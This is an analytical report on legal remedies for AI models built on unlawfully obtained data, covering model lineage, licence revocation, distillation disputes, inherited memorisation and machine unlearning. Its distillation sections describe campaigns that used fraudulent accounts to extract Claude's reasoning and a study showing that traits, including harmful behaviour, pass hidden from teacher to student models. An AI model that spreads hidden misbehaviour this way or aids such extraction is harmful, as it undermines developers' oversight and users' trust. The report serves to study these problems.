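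When one platform removes models, users can move them to another. In 2025 Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, after pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Payment companies seem to have influenced Civitai more than researchers did, but their pressure affected only the platform whose payments they processed.

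Customers who rent a model depend on the company that hosts it. DeepInfra tells users in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5* that it has replaced the model with a newer one because of low demand and redirects their requests to the replacement. It did this for commercial reasons, but it could have carried out a court order in the same way. The switch affected all its customers at once, whereas Runway's removal affected only people who had not kept a copy.

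### Model family trees

Runway's removal also did not extend to related models. Developers describe these relationships as a family tree, in which each model is the child of the model whose weights it started from. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is itself a child, according to its model card.

| Version | Parent | Data used for its own training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | None | The English-language part of LAION-5B, then a high-resolution subset |
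| 1.2 | 1.1 | English-language images filtered by size, visual appeal and likely watermarks |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | The same filtered images as 1.2 |
| 1.4 and 1.5 | 1.2 | Another subset filtered for visual appeal |
| Inpainting version, which fills in parts of a picture | 1.5 | The same subset as 1.5 |

The English-language part of LAION-5B, where training of version 1.1 began, contained 788 of the links that matched Thiel's list. Any illegal images may therefore have entered the model line before version 1.5 existed, and a remedy based on the training data would also have to cover version 1.5's parent and siblings. Thiel focused his recommendation on 1.5 because it was the version people used most for explicit images.

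The same pattern occurs on a much larger scale. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of its family trees begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which has 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of Granite's 18 children have children of their own.

Their counts include 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, so roughly one model in ten is a documented fine-tune. About 41,000 of these started from a model that was already a fine-tune, and about 11,000 have at least three generations above them. Some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations if compressed and merged models are included. Most documented fine-tunes are one step from a base model, and a notice sent to the owners of their pages would reach a large share of the published descendants.

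These figures cover only the relationships that uploaders chose to record. Records of training data are also incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined about 152,000 models on the same site that had at least one "like", or a descendant with one. It could link only 26 percent of them to a training dataset, sometimes through an ancestor. This is an obstacle to any remedy that depends on knowing which data a model was trained on.

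Derivative models also tend to be less well documented than their parents. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 percent of derivative models have cards with signs of automatic generation. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) summarises research finding that a few base architectures underlie a vast proportion of published models. Withdrawing one base model could therefore affect a great many others, and nobody would have a complete list of them.

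Even the recorded links can be wrong. The archived copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 lists version 1.4 as its base model, although both were developed from the same earlier version. A Hugging Face page for part of the cleaned LAION dataset lists models as trained on that data, although they were last updated in October 2023, more than ten months before LAION released it. A regulator relying on that page could wrongly conclude that the models had never used the old dataset.

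### Recalling a model through its licence

Runway had little legal power to recall copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A commenter in the Hugging Face thread quotes the licence, which grants each user a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy the model and distribute versions of it. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin et al., 2024) explains that this is normal for open-source releases. Microsoft, for example, published the language model WizardLM 2 and quickly deleted it because it had not been tested for toxicity. People had already downloaded and reshared the model, and Microsoft could not revoke their licences.

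Gagnon and colleagues propose a licence that the developer can change later. The developer could make users update to a newer version, accept new restrictions or stop using the model. It would have to treat all users alike, act in good faith to prevent harm or liability, and give users reasonable time to comply (30 days in one example). Anyone who had passed the model on would have to withdraw permission from their own users too.

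Such a licence could turn a remedy against A into an obligation for C. If a regulator ordered A to revoke the licence, C would lose permission to use the weights. A could sue if C kept using them, provided courts accept that a developer has enforceable rights in weights. C would have agreed to that risk when it downloaded the model, which is fairer than imposing the duty afterwards. But a careful company might avoid a base model that its developer could withdraw at 30 days' notice, so developers would have a commercial reason not to use the licence.

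The notice also has to reach C. Jewitt and colleagues found that even when a dataset came with complete licence documents, only 28 percent of the models trained on it kept the copyright notice. Fewer than 6 percent of applications kept the notice of the model they used. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model had a different licence from its parent in 15 percent of cases, usually a looser one. Gagnon and colleagues accept that licence files alone are unlikely to notify everyone downstream of a revocation.

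### Tracing a model without its paperwork

Researchers are trying to infer a model's ancestry from the model itself. One test in *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) used 13 public image generators and five merges, which combine the weights of two parents. The set included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four of its fine-tuned versions. Every model received the same 400 captions and random starting points, and the researchers compared the resulting fingerprints with the documented family tree. The correlation between the two was 0.46, on a scale where 1 would mean they ranked every pair of models in the same order. A regulator could use a result like that to decide which models to investigate, but it would be poor evidence for ordering a company to delete one.

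*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a method for language models that assumes each fine-tuned model has exactly one parent and no model in the line is missing. The first assumption fails for merged models, and the second fails whenever a company fine-tunes a model privately and publishes only a later version.

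## Distilled models: what passes from teacher to student

Distillation makes a model's ancestry harder to trace, because a distilled model's parent and teacher can be different models. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described collecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had a smaller OpenAI model translate the answers and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. The new model started from Qwen's weights and has none of o1's, so a family tree like Hugging Face's would show Qwen as the parent and might not mention o1.

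E, the distiller in the invented supply chain, could face legal trouble for two unrelated reasons. E itself may have wronged A by training a competing model on A's answers, in breach of A's terms of use. Or A may have wronged the diary-keepers by unlawfully training its model on their diaries, in which case the question would be whether anything of theirs reached E's model.

### How distillation works

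A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In soft distillation, the developer trains the student to match those probabilities:

1. The developer runs the same text through both models and records the probabilities that each gives for the next token at every position.
2. It calculates how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
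3. It adjusts the student's weights to shrink the gap, and repeats this over a large number of texts.

The gap at one position, called the loss, is

$$L = T^2 \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where *p* is the teacher's probability for token *i*, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the text so far is "The patient felt", and the teacher gives "dizzy" 70 percent, "faint" 20 percent and "sick" 10 percent, while the student gives them 40, 30 and 30. With *T* set to 1, the loss is about 0.20.

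The developer divides both models' scores by the temperature, *T*, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 would change the teacher's 70, 20 and 10 percent to about 52, 28 and 20, so the student learns more from the teacher's less likely choices. The factor *T*² keeps the adjustments to the weights at a similar size as *T* changes. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised this method in 2015.

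Hard distillation, which dates from 2016 for text, is simpler. The developer sends the teacher prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student on them as if people had written them. If the teacher writes "dizzy", the loss in the example is −log 0.4, or about 0.92, and it reaches zero only when the student gives "dizzy" a probability of 1. The student never learns that "faint" was also a reasonable choice. Providers of hosted models usually return text without the full probabilities, so E would have had to use hard distillation, which required only an ordinary customer account.

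### The accusations against Chinese developers

The best-known dispute over distillation is about terms of use. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing models without its permission. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to US lawmakers in February 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026).

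Anthropic gave more detail the same month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
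| Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces training data for a reasoning model. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

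This is good evidence of who sent the requests, but weaker evidence of how much Claude contributed to the resulting models. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges, but that is 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai dataset.

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it described as competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026). The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, but Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By September 30 OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses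 top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Earlier that month, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. People familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

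None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment, but China's commerce ministry did respond to the accusations. In July it denied the claims about Kimi K3 and added that developers in both countries distil models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September it called distillation a neutral technique, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. Distillation can be legitimate, and Anthropic itself says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions.

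### What the American companies and government want done

Distillation is not in itself illegal, so the providers' most obvious claim is breach of contract. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and a firm that downloads a published collection of Claude's answers may not have agreed to any terms. Copyright is unlikely to help, because American law protects only works with a human author, and the providers' terms generally assign any rights in an answer to the customer.

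Anthropic has relied on cutting off access. Its announcement mentions no lawsuit and does not call for anyone to delete a model. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by October Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and estimated that the amount of reasoning text distillers could extract had fallen by 90 to 99 percent. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that these blocks and new US chip rules were delaying Chinese releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. But they do not affect student models that developers have already trained.

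In April the White House promised to share intelligence with American developers and to "explore" ways of holding foreign distillers accountable. A House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and let the president freeze their assets. Officials would also have to decide whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports these measures, but says the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one developer's work. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table", according to the Japanese news site PC Watch. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou.

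These measures could hurt innocent companies downstream, even though none of them would require a court to order a student model destroyed. Just Security warns that freezing a developer's assets would raise hard questions for American firms that built products on its open-weight models.

The Senate's defence bill would reach even further down the chain. Section 1651, as Zhou describes it, would bar the Department of Defense from using models made by listed Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, or models "substantially derived" from theirs through fine-tuning, merging or distillation. In the invented chain, it would treat C and E alike, although E has none of A's weights. A separate House bill would stop federal agencies from buying software built on restricted Chinese models. Neither bill was law in mid-October.

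The bills are poor precedents for a remedy over unlawful training data, because they restrict models by origin, and a buyer may refuse a product for almost any reason. They do show that legislators are willing to extend a restriction to models distilled from another model's outputs. Anyone enforcing the bills would also have the practical problem of identifying those models.

### A complaint from a company with disputed data of its own

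Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books six months before it accused the Chinese developers, and OpenAI had lost a court case to GEMA in Munich. This raises a fair question about whether either company is well placed to complain that someone took its work without permission.

In American law, this is mainly a question of unclean hands, a doctrine that lets a court refuse an injunction to a claimant who has behaved wrongly. The wrong has to relate directly to the dispute. How Anthropic obtained novels is unrelated to how MiniMax obtained accounts, so the doctrine would probably not stop Anthropic from suing.

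The developers' own arguments about training are a bigger problem for them. Judge Alsup held that training on books was lawful and that keeping pirated copies was not. If a court applied the same distinction to distillation, training a student on Claude's answers would be lawful, but using fraudulent accounts to get them would not. The distiller might have to pay for access and delete the saved answers, but it would keep the student model. A developer that wanted more would probably rely on *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where the court counted it against Ross that it had used Westlaw's work to build a competing product. Authors are already making that argument against the developers.

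A successful claim by A against E would not help the diary-keepers either. If E paid A for the value of the answers, A would make even more money from a model it had trained on their diaries.

### Whether students reproduce their teacher's data

The most detailed experiment on language models is in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), by Borkar, Chadha and colleagues at Meta. They fine-tuned a large model, the teacher, on a million passages of web text, then trained two identical small models on the same passages. The baseline learned from the text in the ordinary way, while the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities.

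In the memorisation test, each model received the first 50 tokens of a passage. The passage counted as memorised if the model's next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. The test was repeated with three families of models.

| Family | Teacher | Student | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 8.90% | 0.09% | 0.40% |
| Qwen-3 | 3.45% | 0.26% | 0.86% |
| Pythia | 0.33% | 0.07% | 0.17% |

The student memorised less than half as much as the baseline in every family, although it was better at predicting new text. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary training pushes a small model to put nearly all its probability on the exact next word, even in a passage too complex for it, while distillation lets the student spread probability over several words.

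These totals include passages that a small model would have memorised without a teacher. To measure inheritance, the researchers looked at 1,955 passages that the Pythia teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. The student reproduced only 18 of them, or 0.9 percent. A second student was trained by hard distillation, the kind available to E, in which the student learns only from text the teacher has generated. It reproduced 50, almost three times as many but still very few.

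The experiment probably overstates the risk in E's case. The researchers produced the hard student's training text by giving the teacher the first 50 tokens of every passage, in effect prompting it to recite them. E would have asked ordinary questions and not known how any diary entry began. If diaries made up 2 percent of the 50 inherited passages, the same share as in A's training text, E's student would have inherited one diary passage.

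One memorised passage might still be enough for a regulator, because the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity applies to each person separately. E could reduce the risk by screening its training text. The teacher and the baseline had also memorised about 96 percent of the text that the first student memorised, and such text tends to be repetitive and easy to compress. When the researchers removed all 706 passages that the student had memorised and repeated the distillation, the new student memorised four.

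Other experiments are less reassuring. Dankers and Raunak (2025), cited by Borkar and colleagues, found that in machine translation, students typically inherit what their teacher memorised. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that if a teacher can recite its training data, any student trained on its outputs is exposed to that data, especially in hard distillation.

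*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) showed that a student can even recover data missing from its own training set. Teachers memorised random data, which contains no patterns to learn, and students were trained on the teachers' probabilities for only part of it. In some cases, the students then got the withheld part entirely right, because they had received enough probabilities to reconstruct the teacher's behaviour on every possible input. This is a laboratory result with purely random data, and a customer who receives only text gets far less information. The result matters more for a company that distils its own model and can see all the probabilities.

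For image generators, the amount of memorised material that passes to the student depends heavily on the teacher. *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports tests of a method for making image generators faster. In the most extreme test on small pictures, the memorisation rate was 74.5 percent for the teacher and 33.5 percent for the student. In a milder test it fell from 13.9 to 5.7 percent, and in one test on a different set of pictures it fell from 7.4 percent to zero. Distillation reduced copying in each of these tests, but a student that still copies a third of the time would probably remain open to a claim like Getty's.

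So a court could not assume that a student does or does not contain its teacher's training data. The evidence for text suggests that most students contain little of it, which is also why some researchers use distillation to remove knowledge from a model.

### What a student can reveal without reciting anything

A student might reveal that a person's data was in the teacher's training set without reproducing any of it. Researchers test for this with membership inference, which compares a model's response to an item with its responses to similar items it has not seen. In 2023, Jagielski and colleagues ran such attacks through distilled models and concluded that distillation alone gives only limited privacy. The attacks could work even when the developer had never shown the teacher the tested items during distillation. They worked best when the teacher's and student's training data were similar.

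Membership is a weaker finding than memorisation, and it would not satisfy the Munich court, which required a recognisable copy. Revealing it can still do harm, because anyone who learned that a woman's entry was in A's dataset would know that she had kept a diary of medical symptoms.

Traits can also pass from teacher to student through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. The new model chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12 percent before the training. The same method passed on harmful behaviour from a teacher that the researchers had trained to misbehave.

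The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models. The researchers also proved that, if the two share their starting weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. The effect would probably not occur in E's student if E had started from an unrelated model, but it would occur in the models of C-type firms that take A's open weights and train them on answers from A's hosted version.

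This matters most within A, because developers routinely distil their own models, often into smaller versions and sometimes from a shared starting point. If a regulator ordered A to delete its large model and A kept a small one distilled from it, inspecting the small model's training text might not reveal everything that had passed between them. Subliminal learning does not show that diaries would pass this way, since a liking for owls is not personal data. But it is a reason for an order to list A's own distilled models expressly, and the company's records will show which they are. The FTC's broader wording, "derived in whole or in part", would arguably cover them already.

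### Proving that one model was distilled from another

A claimant can look for evidence in the teacher's logs or in the student itself. Anthropic used its logs, including IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata, and information from other companies that had seen the same customers. It says it has "high confidence" in its attributions but gives no error rate.

Anthropic gives an error rate for its automatic detector, which looks for extraction while it is happening. Zhou reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to accounts, the detector could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million honest customers. Zhou gives no figure for how many distillers the detector misses. The error rate also concerns suspicious requests, which a company can send without training a model on the answers.

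The American agencies suggest the more aggressive step of altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly flagged as distillers would then receive worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

The diary-keepers cannot use the logs, because A holds them. A family-tree test like those researchers have tried on fine-tuned models would not help much either, since it relies on resemblances that come from shared weights, and E's model shares none with A's. Similar answers prove little on their own, because both models could have learned from a web full of chatbot text. Brockman could not say in July whether Kimi K3 came partly from OpenAI's models, although OpenAI knows those models better than anyone.

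The most promising test of the student itself requires the provider to watermark its model's text before the distiller collects it. The provider does this by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key. In a 2024 experiment, Sander and colleagues found that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a faint trace of the pattern. When they had the student's weights, they could detect the trace even if only 5 percent of the training text came from the watermarked model, and chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 times. Translating the text, as the Shanghai researchers did, would probably weaken the watermark. The experiment is also more than two years old, and the method would need testing on current models before a court relied on it.

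A claimant who can get into court may find better evidence in documents. In *Ross*, Thomson Reuters could trace its headnotes to the training data because the contractors' memos still existed. If E has kept the answers it collected from A, a court can order E to hand them over, and the publisher of the medical guide could search them for passages from its book. If E has deleted them, the publisher must prove its case from the student model's behaviour alone. Some scholars would therefore make the developer of a derived model prove that its training was clean.

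## Machine unlearning as an alternative to deletion

If Firm A could remove the diaries from its model, a court would have much less reason to order the whole model destroyed. Firm A would keep what the model had learned from the licensed 98 percent of its text, and D's product would keep working. Machine unlearning offers this in principle, but the term covers very different procedures, from retraining a model to training it to avoid a subject, and some of them leave the data's influence in the weights.

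### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning gives A a model that it could have had if the diaries had never been in the training set. There is no single such model, because training involves chance. The software reads the data in random order, for example, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define exact unlearning by probabilities. Take any set *M* of possible models. The chance that A ends up with a model in *M* after training on everything and then unlearning the diaries has to equal the chance that it ends up there after training without them:

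$$P_{\text{unlearned}}(M) = P_{\text{retrained}}(M)$$

A can meet this definition by retraining from scratch on the licensed text. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) overstates the difficulty when it calls retraining computationally intractable for large language models. OpenAI told the Munich court in the GEMA case that it needs about six months to train a new model, so a developer can leave unlawful data out of its next version, though it cannot retrain for every individual erasure request.

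Approximate unlearning accepts a model that only resembles the retrained one. A few methods guarantee how close the resemblance is. One that Bourtoule and colleagues discuss, by Guo and others, limits the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P_{\text{unlearned}}(M)}{P_{\text{retrained}}(M)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

Certified unlearning uses a number, ε, to limit how much the probability of getting any particular model can differ between unlearning the data and retraining without it. If ε is zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 10.5 percent. The method works well for simple models such as linear regression. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nearly all methods with such proofs were developed for older kinds of machine learning and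 do not transfer directly to generative models. Most unlearning methods for language models therefore have test results but no guarantee.

Nobody can verify exact unlearning by inspecting a model's weights, because the same weights can result from different training data, and training twice on the same data can produce different weights. A regulator would instead need to audit A's training code and records, as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest.

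### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues made exact unlearning cheaper by preparing for it before training. Their method, sharded training, works as follows:

1. The developer splits the training data into *S* parts, called shards, and puts each record in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate sub-model on each shard, and the sub-models exchange no information.
3. To answer a question, it asks every sub-model and combines the answers, for instance by majority vote.
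4. To remove a record, it deletes the record from its shard and retrains only that shard's sub-model.

The developer can also train each sub-model on its shard in slices and save a copy of the weights before adding each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy saved before the sub-model was trained on the record. For a single request, this makes retraining a sub-model up to 1.5 times faster on average.

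The saving depends on how many shards the unwanted records fall into. If the developer assigns records at random, one record misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, and *k* records all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*. The expected number of shards that contain at least one of the *k* records is therefore

$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^k\right)$$

With 20 shards, the number rises quickly:

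| Records to remove | Expected number of sub-models to retrain, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 19.9 |

The researchers found that the method can be much faster than full retraining, but the advantage disappears once a developer has to remove more than about three records per shard. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it removed 8 records from a dataset of shopping histories 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 records from a set of house-number photos 2.45 times as fast, losing less than two percentage points of accuracy each time. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photos in 1,000 categories, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 records. It also lost 19.45 points on a measure that counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the model's top five, because the sub-models had too few examples of each category to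 learn from.

Random sharding would not help A, because its millions of diary entries would be spread across every shard and it would have to retrain all 20 sub-models. If A had instead put all the diaries in one shard, with nothing else in it, removing them would affect only one sub-model, which A could simply stop using. In *AI Model Disgorgement*, Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023), researchers at Amazon's cloud business, suggest this arrangement for any source that a developer may have to give up all at once. They put the cost of removal at essentially zero.

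The drawback is lower quality from the start. Achille and colleagues warn that a sub-model trained on a single kind of material overfits to it, and that combining several such sub-models would probably make the whole system much worse. A's diary sub-model would have been trained on only 2 percent of the text, all of it people describing their symptoms. A milder version did better in a simulation by Bourtoule and colleagues, who grouped records by how likely their owners were to ask for deletion. Retraining involved fewer records, and accuracy fell from 95.7 to 94.4 percent.

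A separate shard would also help a court with the valuation problem that Kaminski raised. If A could switch off the diary sub-model, an expert could measure how much worse the system became at medical questions. But if a developer isolates a dataset because it doubts the data's legality, the isolation is evidence of those doubts. The developer would then find it hard to claim innocence, and a court could reasonably ask why it used the data at all.

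Developers have to shard the data before training, so they can't apply the method to a model that already exists. Bogen and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example. Cost is also an obstacle for new models, because more shards mean more models to train and maintain. *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning research, gives this trade-off as the reason developers turn to approximate methods.

A compromise is to train a base model on undisputed data and use shards only for the later training. When Bourtoule and colleagues tried this on images with ten shards, the loss of accuracy shrank to about four percentage points, and to less than one on the more lenient top-five measure. C could shard its insurance letters in the same way, but that would not remove anything A's base model had learned from the diaries.

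### Adjusting a finished model

Approximate methods start from the trained model and change its weights. The developer needs a forget set, the text to remove, and usually a retain set, a sample of the text whose effects it wants to keep. It then trains the model to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted text, and the second falls as it gets better at the rest. The number γ sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving the model's other abilities. The methods differ mainly in how they define the first term.

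| Method | What it does with the unwanted text |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Runs training in reverse, so that the text becomes less probable |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | Treats the text as examples of bad answers |
| Maximising entropy | Trains the model to consider every next token equally likely |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Pushes the model's internal signals in a random direction when it reads the text |

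A newer method replaces many small training steps with a few calculated ones. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, update the weights θ as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, G^{-1} \nabla L_F(\theta)$$

Here ∇*L*_F is the direction that most quickly makes the unwanted text less probable, and η sets the step size. The matrix *G* measures how strongly each change in the weights would alter the model's answers on the retain set. Multiplying by the inverse of *G* shrinks the changes that would strongly alter those answers and leaves the others large.

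Researchers compare these methods on standard tests. The closest to A's problem is TOFU, which has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model learns about all the authors and then has to unlearn some of them. Because the authors are fictitious, researchers know exactly what the model has read about them and can train a comparison model that never saw the material on the removed authors. MUSE uses Harry Potter books and news articles, according to *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026). WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge.

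On TOFU, a single step of McKinney and colleagues' method brought the model closer to the retrained one than earlier methods had, and did less damage to the model's other abilities. McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and TOFU is easier than A's task because its models learned about the fictitious authors during fine-tuning, just before unlearning them, whereas A's model was trained on the diaries along with trillions of other tokens.

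Unlearning usually removes more than the developer wants. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which small models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After entropy maximisation, a model still solved 80 percent of the addition and subtraction problems and only 1.3 percent of the multiplication and division problems. Representation misdirection did worse on both, with 62 and 6.8 percent.

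The problem gets worse when the unwanted facts are part of longer passages. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that unlearning in such cases removed the targeted facts and the facts to be kept at a similar rate. A diary entry, for example, may mix one woman's diagnosis with general remarks about migraine.

### Why removed material comes back

The most serious weakness of unlearning is that further training can undo it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, used the unlearning methods NPO and RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from a language model, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems or on sorting news stories. Both methods worked well at first but lost their effect during this ordinary training. RMU had removed more at the start, but its effect faded faster.

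Nobody has a general figure for how often removed material returns, because the result depends on the method, the model and the later training, but the finding is common. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that removed material returned after harmless training with all three methods tested on the TOFU benchmark. A study cited in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* found that even compressing a model's weights, a routine step that makes it cheaper to run, can bring some of the material back.

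Yoon and colleagues found that later training is more likely to undo the removal of a text when its sentences are structured like the removed text's than when it covers the same topic. Researchers had assumed that topic mattered most, but an earlier comparison had given the on-topic texts more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number, most of the difference disappeared. If the same holds for diaries, C's insurance letters may be relatively safe, while a firm that fine-tuned A's model on patients' letters to their doctors would run a greater risk, even if none of A's diarists were among its patients. C's letters could still undo the removal, since school mathematics was enough to do so in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

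An unlearned fact can return even if no trace of it survived in the model. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) tested models that store facts as links between people, places and things. Even a model retrained without certain facts recovered some of them after further training, because the remaining facts implied them. A fair test therefore gives the unlearned model and the retrained model the same further training and compares the results. Without this comparison, a regulator could blame the original developer for the return of facts that a retrained model would also recover.

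Newer methods resist relearning better. Wang and colleagues add a term that penalises the model for being easy to change by fine-tuning, and report an average improvement of 23 percent over RMU across six later tasks. Yoon and colleagues reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning it, which also speeds up unlearning and reduces the damage to other abilities. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO, but still fell short of retraining.

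Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a comparison model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable. By the usual standard of approximate unlearning, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights had kept information that its outputs did not reveal.

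### What a repair does for D, C and E

D, the API customer, benefits first, because its requests go to the repaired model once A installs it on its servers. But retraining, the most thorough repair, is also the most disruptive for D. Achille and colleagues warn that retraining a model even on the same data can change its behaviour enough to disrupt software built around the old version. A small correction to the existing weights would disrupt D less but give the diary-keepers less certainty.

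Unlearning in the parent model does not automatically change C's model, because C's weights are a separate file on its own servers. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have removed the data's influence from those weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* reports experiments in which a fine-tuned model still closely fit the examples its parent was trained on.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks*, argue that unlearning in one model means updating every model descended from it. Sharding does not work well with inherited models, because the developer would have to update each generation in order. Their method uses the original model's data to find which weights matter for the unwanted material, and adjusts all the descendants at once. On image classifiers, it removed one category completely and kept an average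 accuracy of 94.53 percent on the rest. When it was used to remove several categories, accuracy on the rest fell to 84.77 percent.

That method assumes that every participant in the network cooperates. It may suit a company that keeps all its models in-house, but the developer of an open-weight model often cannot identify who owns the models derived from it. Removing a whole category of images also takes less precision than removing one person's diary.

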